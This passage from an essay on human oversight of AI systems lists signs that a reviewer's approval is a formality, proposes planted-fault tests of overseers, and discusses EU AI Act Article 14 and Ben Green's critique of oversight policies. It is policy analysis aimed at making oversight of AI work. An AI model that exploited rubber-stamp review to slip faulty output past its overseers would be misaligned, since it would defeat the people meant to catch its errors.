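- The approval rate doesn't move when it should. If the company switches to a much weaker model or halves the reading time, and the manager still approves 95% of schedules, her verdict probably doesn't depend on the work.
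- Nobody can name a decision that the check changed.
- Reports to the board count the traces that people read but give no estimate of the faults they missed.
- Traces increasingly match the headings on the reviewer's form, while the results stay the same.
- After a serious miss, the company adds another reader or another checklist without finding out why the first reader missed it.

The last two signs follow fairly directly from Power's account. All of these signs are reasons to run the test, but none is proof. A reader may approve nearly everything because nearly everything is good, and a check that has never changed a decision might guard against something that hasn't happened yet.

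Another sign, which Manheim and Homewood describe, is that the system includes people to "check a box" but isn't built to respect their judgement. The easiest way to check for this is to look at what happens when a reviewer says no. If she has to write two pages to justify a rejection but can approve with one click, the design favours approval before she has read anything.

### What the law asks for

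Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the water supply, so a pump scheduler could fall under the rule if a company relied on it for safety.

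The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers much of what a good overseer needs, including knowledge and the power to intervene, but it doesn't specify a detection rate or a test of whether the overseer catches faults. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act assumes oversight works without giving evidence for it, and that it leaves standards bodies to define meaningful oversight. They cite an earlier warning that a human in the loop could become an "empty procedural shell". For some uses of biometric identification, the Act requires two people to confirm a match separately, which should reduce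 careless mistakes but not mistakes that arise because both people lack the same knowledge.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that they relied on people for tasks that, according to the available research, people mostly can't do, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. The policies can make matters worse, because officials feel safe adopting a flawed system and can blame the overseer when it fails.

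Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works, before the public or its representatives decide whether to allow it. A planted-fault test would provide part of that evidence. Green would have the agency show that people actually oversee the system effectively, whereas Article 14 requires a design that allows them to.

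A strict version of this rule could be unfair to AI. An official who decides without a model may never have taken such a test either, and might do worse. A fairer rule would compare the whole arrangement with what the agency would otherwise do, and require the same evidence of both.

Where no test is possible, the demand for evidence still helps decide what to list as a safeguard. If the water company applied Green's standard to its merger, it could list the accountant who verifies the neighbour's debts, after checking that the accountant finds planted mistakes, but not the manager's signature on the recommendation.
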